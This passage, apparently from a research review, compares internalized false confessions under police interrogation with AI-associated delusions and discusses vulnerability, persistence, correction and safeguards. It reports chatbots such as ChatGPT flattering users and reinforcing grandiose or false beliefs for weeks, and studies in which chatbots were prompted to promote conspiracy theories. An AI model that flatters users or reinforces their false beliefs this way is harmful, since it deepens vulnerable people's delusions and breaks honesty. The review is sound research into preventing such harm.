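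These reports show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Nobody verified them, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. The same support group supplied some of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed. Much of what we know about these episodes therefore comes from people who found one organization and blamed a chatbot for what happened to them.

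### Whether "AI psychosis" is the right name

Journalists usually call these episodes "AI psychosis", but many researchers avoid the term. Psychosis normally includes symptoms besides delusions, such as hallucinations or disordered thinking, which Nicholls and colleagues say are typically absent. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", and Moore and colleagues say "AI delusions". Yang and colleagues question even the word "delusion", because the experiences they heard about varied so much.

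The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in the face of conflicting evidence. Brooks gave up his belief soon after Gemini contradicted it, which suggests he was more misinformed than deluded. Many suspects who make internalized false confessions also stop believing they are guilty once they are away from the detectives.

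Researchers disagree more deeply about whether the chatbot causes the delusion. People with delusions have long built new technology into them. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio and television. A manic episode may also have begun before the long chats did. The delusion might therefore have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said, a possibility that Joseph Pierre and colleagues raised in 2025.

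Even when the logs show a chatbot plainly encouraging a delusion, they don't prove that it made the delusion worse, because they don't show what a different reply would have done. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't help either.

Some of the evidence counts against the view that chatbots only attract people who are already ill. Of the reports that Morrin and colleagues examined, 32% mentioned an earlier mental illness and only 6% an earlier psychotic illness, although relatives may not have known about an illness or may have left it out. In most of the reports that gave a date, the trouble started between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and if illness alone were responsible, we wouldn't expect cases to cluster after such a change. But fewer than half of the reports gave a date,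 chatbot use was growing anyway, and the survey opened in August 2025, when episodes from that spring and summer were still easy to remember.

Vasan's view falls between the two. She thought Brooks showed signs of illness, but also that the chatbot had turned a "little spark" into a "full-blown fire". Ofshe and Leo have a similar disagreement with Gudjonsson about how much a suspect's vulnerability matters.

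## Who is most susceptible

Courts sometimes have to decide how much a suspect's vulnerability matters. In 2006 a Dutch woman known as Kim V. confessed, after several long interrogations, to stabbing her two small children to death. She soon recanted, saying she had confessed so that she could attend their cremation. A court acquitted her, and the prosecution appealed. The expert witnesses at the appeal disagreed about whether measuring her suggestibility was even relevant (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021, *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions*).

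### How psychologists measure suggestibility and compliance

The Italian schoolchildren described earlier took the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which looks like a memory test to the person taking it. The person recalls a short story, waits about 50 minutes and then answers 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. The examiner then criticises the answers and asks all the questions again.

The test gives two main scores. Yield is the number of misleading questions, out of 15, that the person accepts the first time. Shift is the number of answers, out of 20, that clearly change after the criticism. Kassin and colleagues report that Yield depends largely on cognitive factors such as memory, while Shift has more to do with anxiety and self-esteem. A suspect with a high Yield score might accept a detective's mention of a back door without noticing that it is new. One with a high Shift score might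 correctly say there was no back door, then change his answer when the detective seems displeased.

The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale is a questionnaire of 20 true-or-false statements, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured", that covers eagerness to please and the wish to avoid conflict. A compliant person can go along with a claim without believing it, whereas suggestibility is supposed to involve accepting it. In practice the two overlap. In the original study of 119 adults, which Gudjonsson and colleagues summarise, compliance correlated with both suggestibility scores, Yield (0.40) and Shift (0.53). A high Yield score therefore does not prove that a person believes what the questions imply.

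### The link with false confessions

Otgaar and colleagues pooled five field studies with experiments on a total of about 600 students. In the field studies, researchers gave the scales to suspects or prisoners who said they had falsely confessed, and to comparison groups. The experiments used the computer-crash procedure and compared students who signed the false confession with those who refused.

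In the field studies, the alleged false confessors scored much higher on suggestibility (d = 1.09) and compliance (d = 1.28) than the comparison group. In the experiments, the students who signed were somewhat more suggestible (d = 0.33), but the difference in compliance (d = 0.12) was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.09 means that a randomly chosen alleged false confessor would be more suggestible than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 78% of the time. For a d of 0.33, the figure is about 59%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

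The field results depended heavily on the comparison group.

| Alleged false confessors compared with | Suggestibility (d) | Compliance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 suspects who consistently denied the crime | 2.66 | Not reported |
| 20 defendants who had resisted police questioning | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 15 defendants who had resisted police questioning | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| 104 other forensic cases | 0.68 | 1.13 |
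| 38 offenders who were patients | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Icelandic prisoners who reported no false confession (213 and 298) | 0 | 0.33 |

The biggest differences came from comparisons with people who had resisted police pressure to confess. They are probably unusually hard to influence, so these comparisons exaggerate how far false confessors differ from everyone else. The false confessors in the Icelandic prison were no more suggestible than other prisoners.

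The field figures may be too high for other reasons. Nobody established that these confessions were false. A defendant who wants a court to reject his confession has a motive to appear compliant, and the compliance scale relies on self-report. Gudjonsson, who designed both scales, wrote or co-wrote all five studies. Some of the effect sizes also look too large for the data. Otgaar and colleagues report 0.68 for the comparison with other forensic cases, but their listed means and standard deviations imply about 0.47.

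Other problems could make the link between suggestibility and false confession look weaker than it is. Students have lower suggestibility scores than suspects, and probably less varied ones, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Some prisoners who report a false confession were protecting someone else, which does not require suggestibility. The Icelandic study found that suggestibility was related specifically to internalized false confessions, while compliance was related to false confessions in general. We would expect this if suggestibility affects belief and compliance affects only behaviour.

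The experiments neither confirm nor refute that pattern. Only two tested whether students who came to believe they had hit the key were more suggestible than those who did not. The believers were less suggestible in one study of 34 students (d = −0.42) and more suggestible in another of 219 (d = 0.42). Otgaar and colleagues report an average of 0.00, which gives the two studies equal weight despite their very different sizes. They describe the overall link between suggestibility and false confession as unequivocal, but there is too little evidence to say that about internalized confessions.

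### Youth

Researchers have tested the effect of age in experiments where they knew the people accused were innocent. In 2003, Allison Redlich and Gail Goodman used the computer-crash procedure with 96 people. Those aged 12–13 and 15–16 were more likely to sign a false confession than those aged 18–26, especially when the experimenter presented false evidence. In a later cheating experiment, 14- to 17-year-olds also falsely confessed more often than college students, but mainly to protect the person who had broken the rules.

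Kassin and colleagues attribute adolescents' susceptibility to how they make decisions. By 15 or 16, they do about as well as adults on simple tasks in calm settings, but worse when they are emotional. They also tend to put immediate outcomes ahead of later ones. An interrogation is highly emotional, and confessing seems to offer immediate relief.

Young people sign confessions more readily, but this does not show that they are easier to convince. Gudjonsson and colleagues found that Italian schoolchildren aged 10–12 were more compliant than those aged 13–15 (d = 0.54) and accepted more misleading questions (8.1 against 6.9). But a week later, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the false details they recalled.

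### Disability and mental illness

People with intellectual disabilities make up a disproportionate share of known false confessors. According to Kassin and colleagues, they often struggle to understand their rights, cope with the demands of questioning and make informed decisions. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may blurt out something incriminating. They also tend to give vague answers such as "don't know", which can make police suspect them in the first place.

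These mechanisms mostly concern how a person gets into an interrogation and how well he can defend himself there. This part of the risk should not carry over to chatbot users, who do not need legal rights or have to avoid looking guilty. However, difficulty judging a complicated claim could still put a chatbot user at risk.

People with mental illnesses are also overrepresented among those wrongfully convicted in cases involving false confessions. However, many were diagnosed after conviction, and prison can itself make people ill. A study at an Icelandic police station avoided this problem by assessing people when police interviewed them. Suspects had more psychiatric symptoms than witnesses, and people with more symptoms were more likely to say they had falsely confessed in the past, though those confessions remain unverified.

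The clearest single case is David MacKenzie, who confessed to murdering two elderly women and then to other crimes he could not have committed, including a murder that an assessor had made up to test him. A court overturned his convictions, partly because the other confessions had destroyed his credibility. His case shows that some people will confess to almost anything, but such people are rare, and we can learn little from them about ordinary suspects.

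### Trauma and distrust of one's own memory

People who have been through more adversity, such as abuse, tend to score higher on suggestibility and compliance and to report more false confessions. Kassin and colleagues see this as a sign that trauma reduces people's ability to cope with pressure. Trauma may also make people react to questioning in ways that look deceptive, or make it harder for them to keep track of which details came from the police. The evidence is correlational, and people who remember more adversity may also be more willing to report a false confession.

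Memory distrust is the trait most closely tied to internalized confessions, because it leads a person to rely on what others say happened. In *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) measured memory distrust in 229 Italian-speaking adults. On one questionnaire, participants rated how prone they were to remembering things that had not happened. On another, they rated how well their memory worked in general, which mainly reflects worries about forgetting. Participants also took the suggestibility test and recalled its story again a week later.

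People who feared false memories accepted more misleading questions (a correlation of 0.34) and recalled more false details a week later (0.33). They were not significantly more likely to change their answers after criticism. Worrying about forgetting had no simple correlation with recalling false details. Compliance had a correlation of 0.25 with accepting misleading questions but almost none (−0.03) with recalling the false details later, though it did help predict later recall when the researchers controlled for several other scores.

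A memory-distrust questionnaire therefore looks more useful than a compliance scale for predicting who will still hold a false belief after the conversation ends. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the differences between people. The study also used a story that participants had no reason to care about, and it does not show that distrust caused the errors. People who distrusted their memory recalled slightly less of the story, so some of their distrust was justified.

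### Innocence as a risk factor

Innocence can put a suspect at risk. In the mock-crime experiment described earlier, innocent participants were far more likely than guilty ones to waive their right to silence, even when the interrogator seemed hostile and closed-minded. Later studies found that innocent participants waived their rights even when they fully understood them, and that people with a strong belief in a just world also waived theirs.

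Kassin and colleagues attribute this to a naive faith that innocence will protect a person, and to the common illusion that others can see what we know about ourselves. Innocent participants also show less physical stress than guilty ones when an experimenter first accuses them of cheating. They may become alarmed only when the false evidence appears, after they have already agreed to talk.

No one has tested whether chatbot users have a similar faith, but someone who sincerely wants to know whether his theory is right may assume that a knowledgeable partner would tell him if it were wrong. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, which only makes sense if he thought it would answer honestly.

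### Person and situation

Some scholars doubt that personality matters much. In a 2003 experiment by Robert Horselenberg and colleagues, students risked losing 80% of their payment. The results resembled those of Kassin and Kiechel, and neither suggestibility nor compliance predicted who confessed.

The students in Kassin and Kiechel's experiment had no known disorder, yet 69% of them signed a false confession. People can therefore confess falsely without any special weakness. Traits are also poor predictors of who will give in when the pressure is so strong that nearly everyone does, which may be one reason the experiments found such weak links between traits and false confessions.

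But these results do not show that anyone can be brought to a lasting false belief. Only 28% of Kassin and Kiechel's students came to believe the accusation, which was trivial, and they believed it only for minutes. Shaw and Porter's experiment is stronger evidence, because most of its healthy students said they had believed in an invented event from their youth. Still, those students had little reason to be sure that the event hadn't happened. An innocent murder suspect usually has reason to be sure he didn't commit the crime, and overcoming that certainty may take unusual vulnerability, unusual pressure or both.

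The effects of personal vulnerabilities can also add up over the course of a case. In a 2020 framework that Otgaar and colleagues describe, vulnerable people are at greater risk not just at the moment of confession but at several stages, including early interviews, interrogation and decisions about pleading guilty.

A chatbot puts far less pressure on its users than a detective puts on a suspect, and only a small minority of users enter a delusional spiral. Those who do may be unusually vulnerable, but users also have very different conversations. A chatbot may correct one person's theory on the first day and praise another's for three weeks. If harmful conversations are rare, harm would be rare even if most people were vulnerable to them. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that users' vulnerabilities and habits interact with chatbot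 traits such as sycophancy. So far, this is a plausible hypothesis.

### Proneness to psychosis and mania

The most informative survey of susceptible users is Buck and Maheux (2026), *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. In July 2025 the researchers surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 846 had used generative AI. Of these users, 241 scored at elevated risk on a screening questionnaire about possible early symptoms of psychosis, although a high score is not a diagnosis.

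| | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| See an AI system as a friend | 51% | 29% |
| See an AI system as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| Agree that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28% | 9% |
| Agree that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17% | 3% |

Across all users, risk scores correlated at 0.40 with scores on a new scale of delusion-like experiences involving AI. Part of this correlation is expected because both questionnaires cover unusual thoughts, and someone who already suspects other people will probably suspect AI companies too. Agreeing with a statement on the AI scale is also far from having a delusion, and some of the statements are arguably reasonable, such as that AI systems use people's data to influence world events.

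The survey also cannot show whether the symptoms or the AI use came first. The risk score misses many of the users who report such experiences. Of the 121 people who agreed that AI could reveal they were special, 53 were in the low-risk group.

There are still reasons to expect a causal link. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, so they could give a chatbot's endorsement too much weight. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion*, delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Whether they are a clinical problem depends on how preoccupying, distressing and firmly held they are. A chatbot that keeps returning to an idea could increase both the preoccupation and the conviction.

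Evidence about mania comes mainly from individual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with total insomnia and grandiose delusions. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and confusion, and doctors investigated physical causes. In both cases the chatbot may have shaped what the person believed without causing the illness.

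Past diagnoses are also hard to interpret. About a third of the 185 harm reports that Morrin and colleagues examined mentioned an earlier mental illness. The share was 55% in reports people made about themselves and 9% in reports from relatives and others. The form for relatives and others had no question about diagnoses, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. But without a comparison group of unharmed users, it doesn't show how much a diagnosis raises the risk.

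### Loneliness, attachment and heavy use

Dohnány and colleagues expect lonely and socially anxious people to be at greater risk. A chatbot offers them company without the fear of rejection, and the more they rely on it, the fewer people they have to test their ideas on. People with insecure attachment, who are anxious about close relationships or avoid them, may respond especially strongly to a chatbot that acts like a companion.

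In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. It also rated warning signs, such as the user being vulnerable or treating the AI as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Conversations with stronger warning signs generally had a greater potential for distortion.

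However, both ratings came from the same conversation. A user who tells Claude that his neighbours are plotting against him looks vulnerable and also gives Claude a chance to confirm a false belief, so some of the link between the ratings exists because both rely on the same statements. To predict harm, researchers would need to measure vulnerability before the conversation begins.

Loneliness and heavy use go together, but it is uncertain which causes which. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, notes that loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. It also warns that high usage alone can't explain how chatbots affect people. A programmer, for example, may use one all day without confiding in it. Depression may also contribute. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and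 Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 1,004 Chinese students in which those who depended more on chatbots were more depressed. The survey measured dependence at one point in time, so it does not show who later acquires a false belief.

In Morrin and colleagues' reports, companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at only 20%. Only 23% of reports mentioned intensive use. Both figures may be too low, because people were free to leave these details out. Among reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, which means many people had used a chatbot for a long time before anyone reported harm.

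### Age, trust and familiarity with chatbots

The people in Morrin and colleagues' reports had a median age of 35, and only 7% were under 18. Teenagers may be less likely to find a support group and fill in its form, so these figures don't show that they are less vulnerable.

Chan and colleagues tested whether 17 characteristics predicted who formed more false memories in their experiment on a robbery. People with less experience of chatbots had more false memories, perhaps because they were less sceptical. People with more experience of AI in general also had more, which is harder to explain. An interest in crime investigations was a third, weaker predictor. Age made no significant difference among these adults, and neither did seeing the AI as trustworthy or enjoying effortful thinking.

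These results are exploratory. With 17 characteristics, we would expect about one to appear significant by chance, although the two results for experience are too strong to dismiss easily. The analysis did not test whether a characteristic mattered more with a chatbot than with a written survey, so these characteristics may be linked to misremembering a robbery regardless of how people are questioned. The participants also rated the AI's trustworthiness after the memory test, when the conversation could already have changed their opinion of it.

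No published study appears to have given chatbot users the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale or a memory-distrust questionnaire. This is surprising, because the tests are cheap and well established. Researchers could give people both tests before a conversation like the one in Chan and colleagues' experiment, then check whether the scores predict false memories a week later. Until someone does this, it is only a reasonable guess that suggestible suspects and susceptible chatbot users are the same kind of people.

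### Which risk factors should carry over

Traits that make people believe a false claim are more likely to matter with chatbots than traits that make them give in to pressure.

| Trait | Evidence in interrogation | Evidence with chatbots | Should it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestibility | Large link in field studies, small in experiments | None | Probably, since a chatbot can also introduce false details |
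| Compliance | Large link in field studies, none established in experiments | None | Less, because nobody demands an admission |
| Memory distrust | Prominent in internalized cases; predicts later recall of false details | None | For beliefs about one's own past, but hardly for grand theories |
| Youth | More false confessions in experiments | No effect among adults in one experiment; a case report of a 13-year-old | Partly: weaker impulse control could prolong use, but there is nothing to sign |
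| Intellectual disability and ADHD | Intellectual disability is common among known false confessors; evidence on ADHD is thinner | Hardly studied | Difficulty judging claims should; difficulty with legal rights should not |
| Psychosis or mania | Mental illness in general is common among known false confessors | Correlation of 0.40 between psychosis risk and delusion-like experiences; case reports of mania | Yes, perhaps more strongly, because a chatbot can build on ideas the person already has |
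| Trauma | Correlates with suggestibility, compliance and reported false confessions | Not studied separately | Unclear, since much of the risk comes from stress under questioning |
| Faith that the truth will protect them | 81% of innocent and 36% of guilty participants waived their rights | None | Possibly, as trust that the chatbot would point out an error |
| Loneliness and attachment | Police isolate all suspects, whatever their social lives | Go with heavier use and dependence | Likely to matter more, because users choose whether to return |
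| Little experience of chatbots | The nearest equivalent is not knowing that police may lie | More false memories in one experiment | Likely, if experience makes people more sceptical |

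## How long the beliefs last and what ends or prevents them

In many internalized false confessions, the belief fades once the suspect is away from the detectives. Martin Tankleff, for example, began to doubt his innocence under questioning but soon recanted. A few people keep believing for years, and at least two still had vivid memories of a murder after DNA tests had cleared them.

### From a month to decades

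In the 1970s Icelandic police questioned six people at length, in solitary confinement, about two presumed murders. All six falsely confessed, and courts convicted them. Five of the confessions were internalized, meaning the suspects came to believe them, and Kassin and colleagues report that these beliefs lasted from a month to several years.

False beliefs lasted even longer in the case of the Beatrice Six, in Nebraska. Courts convicted six people of the 1985 rape and murder of an elderly woman. Four of them had confessed after police told them that evidence implicated them and a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed their memories. DNA tests cleared all six 20 years later. According to the WVTF radio interview *After DNA Exoneration, The Beatrice Six Share False Memories Of Murder* (2017), JoAnn Taylor, one of the six, still said years after her exoneration that she could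 recall vivid details of the night of the murder.

Accounts differ on how many of the six came to believe they were guilty. UC Irvine's *False memories led to guilt admissions in 1989 Nebraska murder* (2017) says five did and that all five took plea deals. Kassin and colleagues mention only the four who confessed. Both say two had lasting memories of the crime. These cases are well known because they are extreme, and nobody has established what share of internalized confessions last this long.

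### What seems to keep a belief alive

Both cases had features that most interrogations lack. The Icelandic suspects spent long periods alone, and hardly anyone but the investigators could tell them what had happened. In Nebraska, a psychologist endorsed the idea of repressed memories. That idea can explain a missing memory at any time, so it could outlast the interrogation. The convictions then made the false story the official one for two decades. These influences acted together, so the cases can't show which mattered most.

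Repetition probably also helps the beliefs last. In *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), people explained why they still believed in a childhood event after learning that researchers had invented it. One said it felt real because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory".

A chatbot can repeat a false idea in every conversation, especially if it stores notes from past chats, and it can endorse the idea in the language of an expert. But no court judgment supports the user's belief, and most of what he reads or hears elsewhere will contradict it or at least fail to support it. His belief should therefore be easier to weaken once he consults other sources.

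### Undoing false memories in the laboratory

In 2021 the psychologist Aileen Oeberst and colleagues tried to plant false childhood memories and then remove them. According to Greene and colleagues, the participants' parents supplied plausible events that had not happened, such as getting lost or having an accident, and interviewers asked the participants about them in three sessions. The interviewers used only mild suggestion with one group. They also had the second group picture the events and urged them to try harder. By the third interview, 27% of the first group and 56% of the second had a false memory.

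The researchers then reminded participants that a photograph or a relative's story can feel like one's own memory, and explained that people can develop false memories. Afterwards only 15% and 23% still reported a false memory. The interviewers did not have to say which event was false, so the method could also be used when nobody knows what really happened. The University of Portsmouth (2021), whose researchers took part, reported that the method left true memories undamaged.

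Belief was harder to remove than memory. About 60% of the group exposed to strong suggestion still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, after the researchers had told them the truth, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it. Some of them may have been right, since parents can forget that a child once got lost.

Greene and colleagues tested a more direct correction on the 123 people from the Irish version of the shopping-mall experiment. The interviewer told them the research team had made up the event, and explained how and why.

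| When participants answered | Remembered the event | Believed it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 13.8% | 52% (asked only of those with no memory of it) |
| Straight afterwards | 11% | 6.8% |
| Three days later | 6% | 8% |

Here people stopped believing at once, while their memories took longer to fade. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event straight after the correction, nine no longer believed it had happened. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. The psychologist Jean Piaget had one. He could still picture a man trying to kidnap him as a child long after his nanny admitted she had invented the story. A cleared suspect could accept that she is innocent and still picture the crime, so a vivid memory alone doesn't prove that she still believes she is guilty.

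This correction was about as strong as possible because it came from the people who had invented the event. Participants had also held the belief for only a few weeks, and nothing in their lives depended on it.

The gentler method did not help in a later randomized test. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) asked 294 people which of various childhood events had happened to them. About a week later, the researchers told participants they had each confirmed five events, including one they had denied. At this stage, 18.4% accepted or remembered the false event. Half the participants then received training about the sources of memories, and everyone went through the procedure again. The rate rose to about 25% in both groups.

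The difference may lie in where participants thought the suggestion came from. Oeberst's participants thought the events came from their parents, so a reminder that relatives' stories can be mistaken for memories gave them a specific source to doubt. Bücken's participants thought they were looking at their own earlier answers. A chatbot user who thinks a theory is his own idea is in a similar position, so a general warning about outside influence may not help him either.

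### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), eight-minute conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and in the first experiment belief had not risen again two months later. In that experiment, 27.4% of the people whose chatbot argued against their theory ended up thinking it was more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of people who chatted about something else. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

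*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. No other change made a detectable difference, including warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, and halving the length of the replies, though the experiment could have missed small differences.

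In a second experiment, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8, compared with 1.4 for a chat on an unrelated topic. Correction apparently doesn't need the long hours or the built-up rapport of delusional spirals.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that talking with an AI reduced these beliefs even when people thought it was human. A well-informed friend could perhaps do as well, but few people have a friend who can answer every argument for a belief such as a new theory of physics.

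The method also works on very new beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about both events. They may also have made people less receptive to other conspiracy theories one to two months later, but the evidence for this was only suggestive.

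Most participants in these studies still leaned towards their theory after the conversation. In *Just the Facts*, only 16.5% and 23.1% of those who had leaned towards it came to lean against it. The participants also hadn't spent weeks developing the theory with a chatbot that praised it. Most importantly, the researchers had told the chatbot to disagree. The experiments show that people respond to good counterevidence from a chatbot, but the chatbots in delusional spirals mostly failed to offer it.

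### How people leave a delusional spiral

No published study appears to have followed users through a spiral and out of it. The best available figures come from the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues examined. In the 84 that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, with the middle half ranging from six weeks to nine months. Some episodes were still going on, so their full duration may be longer. Only eight reports recorded a recovery, 30 recorded continuing symptoms, and the rest recorded neither.

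All eight recoveries were in reports that people made about themselves, and none were in the 90 reports from relatives and others. People who still hold the belief have little reason to report themselves to a support group, while relatives are most likely to write when things are going badly. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people recover.

Allan Brooks stopped believing in his discovery as a result of describing it to a second chatbot, Gemini. ChatGPT then admitted to him that the work was not real, but an admission from a chatbot that agrees with its user is no better evidence than its earlier praise. Gemini's assessment was better evidence because Brooks had not persuaded Gemini to reach it.

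A failed prediction can also end the belief. *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (CBS News, 2026) describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles who went to the beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with a fellow writer named Aven. The date was part of a delusion she had developed with ChatGPT, and nobody came. Such a failure is hard to ignore because it happens outside the chat. But the user may ask the chatbot to explain it, as Brooks did when the experts he had warned did not reply, and the explanation can preserve the belief. A grand theory of mathematics may also never produce a prediction that its author can check for himself.

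The third way these beliefs can end is through other people. Greene and colleagues note that people often stop believing in a memory when someone tells them that the event did not happen. This can fail with beliefs formed in chatbot conversations. Some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had rejected their families' concerns. If the conspiracy experiments are a guide, a relative who answers the user's specific arguments should be more persuasive than one who only expresses worry. However, argument is no substitute for medical treatment when someone is in a manic episode.

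A person can stay attached to a chatbot after the belief has ended. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues quote a participant who felt betrayed by a chatbot but told it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Someone who feels this way may well return to the same conversation.

### Interrogation reforms and their chatbot equivalents

Preventing these beliefs would be better than correcting them. Most of the reforms Kassin and colleagues discuss have a rough equivalent for chatbots, but researchers have tested few of these equivalents.

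| Interrogation reform | Nearest chatbot measure | Evidence for the chatbot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time | Break reminders or session limits | Analogy only |
| Ban on false evidence | Training for accuracy | Experiments that measured people's beliefs |
| Recording | Access to one's own logs | Analogy only |
| Independent adult in the room | A trusted contact | Analogy only |
| Open questions in place of accusation | Questioning a claim before building on it | Tests of replies and simulated users |
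| Keeping the confession from forensic examiners | A fresh chat without stored memory | Tests of replies |

**Time limits.** Since 1986, detained suspects in England and Wales have had a right to eight hours of continuous rest in any 24. Kassin and colleagues propose that American police should need a supervisor's permission to question someone beyond a set time. They base this on the length of interrogations in known false-confession cases and on research into isolation and sleep loss, but they cite no comparison of false confessions before and after such a limit. A break reminder is much weaker, because the user can dismiss it and can resume the same conversation after a break. A pause long enough for a night's sleep would be closer to the English rule.

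**False evidence.** England, Germany, Japan and all the Nordic countries, among others, ban false-evidence ploys. In the United States, Illinois and Oregon banned police from lying to minors during interrogation in 2021, and at least eight more states have passed similar laws. The experiments that Catlin and colleagues pooled support such bans. Kassin and colleagues add that false evidence affects a suspect in the same way whether or not the detective believes it, so a chatbot needs to be accurate, not just free of any intent to deceive.

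Requiring accuracy is also the best-tested safeguard for chatbots. As described earlier, telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. An expanded version of that study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), also found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed that an accurate chatbot can still mislead by choosing which facts to report.

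In 2010, nine American states required police to record at least some interrogations, and 30 do now. In one experiment, 61 investigators questioned mock suspects, and the investigators who knew a camera was running used minimization less. In another, officers' written reports left out many of the tactics they had used. People who read those reports were more likely to misjudge innocent suspects as guilty than people who read transcripts. Recording doesn't seem to silence suspects. In a study of 122 real suspects, none of those told about the camera refused to go on.

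A recording also lets a questioner discover his own mistakes. James Trainum, a retired detective, obtained a confession from a woman who turned out to be innocent. Years later he watched the recording and saw that he had unwittingly shown her evidence, which she then worked into her confession. A chatbot user can likewise reread a conversation to see who first suggested an idea. But Brooks could reread his whole log for three weeks and it did not protect him, so access alone is probably not enough. Detectives are more careful on camera because someone else may watch the recording, but usually nobody else reads a user's chats.

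**An independent adult.** British police must have an "appropriate adult" present when they question a minor or a vulnerable person. American states that involve parents have had less success, because parents often don't know how to protect a child in an interrogation. Kassin and colleagues therefore want a defence lawyer present as well. A trusted contact for a chatbot user could face the same difficulty, as Brooks's friends did when they were drawn into his belief. A contact would probably be more useful if they could read the conversation and knew whom to ask about it.

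After England and Wales adopted PEACE, an information-gathering interview method, studies of recorded interviews found that police were less confrontational. In experiments, information-gathering interviews produce fewer false confessions than accusatory ones. A chatbot could follow the same principle by asking what would show that an idea is wrong before helping to develop it. Some models already do something similar. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, one rater observed that GPT-5 had "de-escalated" a test user's more delusional impulses. In the simulation by Shimgekar and colleagues, delusional language grew more slowly when the chatbot adjusted its replies to signs of delusion. Neither study tested whether such replies weakened real users' beliefs.

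Knowing about a confession can change how a fingerprint examiner reads a print, so Kassin and colleagues want police to keep confessions from forensic examiners. Starting a new chat without stored memory protects a chatbot's judgment in a similar way. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that longer message histories increased delusional replies, and that each additional 100 earlier messages raised the rate of replies expressing a personal relationship with the user by about 6 percentage points. Longer histories had no clear effect on sycophancy, so a new chat may flatter a user as much as the old one did. The user should therefore describe his idea neutrally, ideally as someone else's.

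### What companies do and what the law requires

Companies have adopted several of these measures. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. ChatGPT users can also export their conversations or open a temporary chat that does not draw on stored memory. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress, which is a limited kind of trusted contact. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025.

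New York's law on AI companions took effect that same month. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, as well as a notice that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

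These rules address suicide more directly than false belief. Brooks always knew he was talking to a machine. In 57 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues examined, the person believed the AI was conscious, which someone can believe while knowing it isn't human. Neither law limits how long an adult can talk to a chatbot or requires its answers to be accurate. Both are written for companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a human relationship, and it is less clear how they apply when someone uses a general chatbot to work on a theory. Moore and colleagues mention a broader, non-statutory effort in which 42 states demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs".

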